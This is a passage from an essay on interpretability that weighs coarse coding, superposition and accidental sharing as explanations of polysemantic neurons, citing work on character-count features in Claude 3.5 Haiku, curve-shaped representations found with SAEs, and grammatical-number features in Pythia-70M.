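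The argument confuses what a unit contributes with what the whole layer represents when the unit is active. Coarse coding implies that one unit's label can't tell us what the layer represents, but the unit's own contribution may still have a single description. Hinton and colleagues describe each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of an item, and each connection as a small inference from one microfeature to another. They warn that even someone who has set all of a network's connections by hand may only seem to understand it, if its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interactions. But a unit's label could be correct even if it explains little about the network's behaviour.

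A unit's contribution can even stay the same whatever the other units do. Suppose a later neuron detects cars by adding the activations of neurons A and B, and turns on if the total exceeds 1.5. A car wheel gives both neurons an activation of 1, so the total is 2 and the car neuron turns on. A cat ear activates only neuron A, so the total is 1 and the car neuron stays off. Neuron A adds 1 in both cases, although whether that is enough to turn on the car neuron depends on neuron B. We still need a list to describe what activates neuron A because its triggers are unrelated, not because it works together with neuron B.

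The argument therefore needs another premise, that the range of inputs a unit responds to has no short description. Broad tuning gives us no reason to believe this. If anything, it should make units easy to describe in vague terms.

### Unrelated triggers

A unit that responds to a broad range of neighbouring items should fit a label such as "a dot near this point" or "an animal". But many neurons respond to items that don't look like neighbours. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites three from the image classifier ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and the third to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, so they could belong to one broad range, but it is hard to see how the birds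 fit in.

A defender of coarse coding could reply that the theory allows a unit to respond to items with unrelated meanings. In the word-set network, a unit for words beginning with "ca" was useful even though cats, cars and caps have little in common, because the other active units ruled out the wrong meanings.

This reply is right, but if a unit's set can be arbitrary, the theory can't explain why a network has a neuron for cats and cars rather than one for cats and dogs. Superposition at least suggests a reason, which is that features can overlap with little interference if they rarely occur together. Hinton's sets were also less arbitrary than they seem, since each had a short label in terms of spelling. A neuron in a language model responds to the activations of other units rather than to letters, so what it responds to may have no short description.

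A better reply is that seemingly unrelated triggers might be neighbours on a dimension researchers haven't considered. Recent work on how a language model counts characters shows this can happen.

### A coarse code for counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, handles text with a fixed line width. To predict where a line will end, the model must track how many characters the line already contains, even though its input is a list of tokens with no visible length. For example, a 50-character line that already contains 42 characters has room for a space and "tin", but not for a space and "aluminum".

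In a learned dictionary similar to an SAE, they found ten features that together represent the number of characters so far. One feature is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. If both are active, the count is probably between 45 and 55. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths narrow the count down further. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges.

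Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, with nearby counts close together, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. To check that the model uses this curve, they removed the dimensions that contain it. This had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts changed whether the model ended the line.

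The model then compares the count with the line width, again using a combination of components. These are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. One head has similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, so it can't distinguish these cases by itself. Other heads respond most strongly at other distances from the end of the line, and the sum of all the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

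Someone who looked only at the words that activate the feature for 35 to 55 characters would probably find nothing in common among them, because any word can activate it in the right part of a line. So defenders of coarse coding are sometimes right that seemingly unrelated triggers are neighbours on an overlooked dimension. But once we know the dimension, we can give the feature a single label, "about 35 to 55 characters into the line". The label is vague, as we would expect from broad tuning, but it predicts new triggers. Nobody has found a dimension that gives the cat-and-car neuron such a label.

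This is the clearest evidence of a coarse code in a language model, but the ten features are directions in the residual stream, not neurons. Also, although the curve is part of the model, the dictionary may have determined which range of it each feature covers. Bhalla and colleagues point out that different sets of features can cover the same curve equally well, which could explain why SAEs learn different features when retrained.

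Hinton's efficiency argument also doesn't apply here, because a character count has only one dimension. Ten on-off units with one range each have 20 endpoints, so they can distinguish at most 21 stretches of the line, however wide the ranges are. The features do better only because their activations vary in strength. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve differently. Placing the counts at even intervals along a straight line would require either very large activations for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring ones. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the counts apart without either problem.

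Other concepts have a similar structure. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama's activations for days of the week, temperatures and colours form curves or surfaces. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly. An SAE could represent such a curve with a few features that are active all along it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. The SAEs they trained were between these two extremes, and spread each curve over many more features than it has dimensions.

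Bhalla and colleagues then looked for groups of features that represent the same curve. Features in a group might be active together, or they might cover different stretches of the curve and so rarely be active together. The researchers therefore measured both tendencies, after allowing for how often each feature is active. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, this method separated the groups much better than comparing the features' directions did. The researchers also used it to find a group they had not been looking for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

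Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the whole group of features has a geometric meaning. They are right about the shape of the curve, since no single feature can show that the days of the week form a circle. But some of their features respond mainly to one day, and the name of that day, such as "Tuesday", would be a good label.

### The same dispute about brains

Gurnee and colleagues compare the character-count features to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular area. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much we can learn from the responses of single cells. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, the dominant view for about a century was that we should understand the brain through the responses of individual neurons and their roles in circuits. Some cells seem to support this view, such as those Quian Quiroga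 and co-authors recorded, which appear to represent highly abstract concepts.

Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that such selective cells support local representations over distributed ones. Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that his view of distributed representations was too narrow, since these can also include highly selective units. They also argued that it is hard to specify what a unit is supposed to represent under the local account. The word "or" causes the same problem for labels on artificial neurons.

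A cell can also look more selective than it is, because researchers can test it on only a small sample of the things a person knows. Suppose a cell responds to 50 things out of 10,000, and researchers show the person 100 of the 10,000 at random. The cell has a 60% chance of responding to none of them and a 31% chance of responding to exactly one. So if it responds at all, there is a 77% chance that it seems to have a single trigger. Artificial neurons are easier to test thoroughly, since we can run them on billions of tokens.

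Other brain cells respond to combinations of variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. This can be useful even when there are plenty of cells. Suppose an animal should respond if exactly one of two lights, x and y, is on. If one cell detects x and another detects y, a later cell that adds up their weighted activations can't solve the task. Each light alone has to push the later cell over its threshold, so both together will push it even further. A third cell that is active only when both lights are on solves the problem, because

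x + y − 2xy

is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise.

Shi and colleagues describe work by Rigotti and co-authors (2013), who measured how many independent dimensions the activity of prefrontal cortex cells varied along across the conditions of a task. With more dimensions, a simple readout can make more distinctions. The recorded cells reached the maximum number of dimensions after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling the data, while simulated cells that each responded to a single variable did not. In a model by Orhan and Ma (2015), however, mixing stimuli in the cells' responses made the individual stimuli harder to recover, and did so more than halving the strength of the responses.

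A neuron may also have several triggers because the mixture helps later neurons compute something. This differs from superposition because every variable in these models has a value on every trial, whereas superposition works because most features are absent most of the time.

### Telling the explanations apart

Coarse coding, superposition and accidental sharing all imply that a neuron can have several triggers, but their other predictions differ. In the table, "coarse coding" means that similar items share units, because the theory doesn't make these other predictions if arbitrary sets of items can share a unit.

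| Test | Coarse coding | Superposition | Accidental sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the triggers similar? | Yes, on some dimension | Not necessarily | No more than chance |
| Do they occur together? | Rarely | Rarely | As often as any two features |
| What happens if we remove the neuron? | Slightly more errors on many similar items | Slightly more errors on several unrelated items | Large errors on the few features that share it |
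| Do labels improve along other directions? | Not much, as ranges remain broad | Yes | Only if we separate positive from negative activations |

Similar triggers are evidence for coarse coding only if they are more similar than we would expect without it. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and co-authors, in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. This may be because similar inputs tend to have similar activation vectors, so a direction that scores one highly will probably score the others highly. A fair test would compare a neuron's triggers with those of random directions in the same layer and control for spelling, which can make activations similar even when meanings differ.

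Checking whether a neuron's triggers occur together can't distinguish coarse coding from superposition, but it could provide evidence against both. In the toy models of superposition, the features with overlapping directions were the ones that rarely occurred together. Testing this in a language model requires a list of its features, and an SAE might give a misleading list. Mencattini and colleagues argue that SAEs merge concepts that are often present together, even if the concepts are independent. For example, two independent concepts that each occur in half of all texts will occur together in a quarter of them. If the SAE merges two of a neuron's triggers into one feature, we will miss that they occur together.

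Results from changing single neurons are mixed. When Hinton and colleagues removed a unit from their simulated word network, errors became slightly more common for several words. Accidental sharing predicts a larger effect, since each feature depends on a single neuron. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron in GPT-2 XL had the expected effect, which fits coarse coding or superposition better. But Arora and colleagues could often change Llama's answers about state capitals by scaling one neuron. Neither the GPT-2 XL nor the Llama experiment compared the effects on several triggers of the same neuron, so they don't show whether the damage falls on similar items or unrelated ones.

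Learning could provide a further test. Hinton and colleagues describe a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Gorillas have a similar pattern of active units, so the network also becomes more likely to treat them as liking onions. If coarse coding explains a neuron's triggers, teaching the model something new about one of them should usually improve its guesses about the others, whereas if the triggers are unrelated, any change in those guesses is just interference.

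There is more direct evidence that labels can fit other directions better than they fit single neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov used SAEs to study how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. In prompts such as "the men in the park", removing features for "plural" from the subject made the model produce singular verbs, such as "is" instead of "are". The reverse change also worked. Features for "singular" were less effective, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

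For grammatical number, a label can fit both what a learned direction responds to and what it does. Coarse coding doesn't help much to explain why such a direction has a clearer label than single neurons do, because a property with only two values has no range to divide into overlapping parts. Superposition would explain it, but so would perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute polysemantic neurons to this kind of change of axes, which doesn't require a shortage of neurons.
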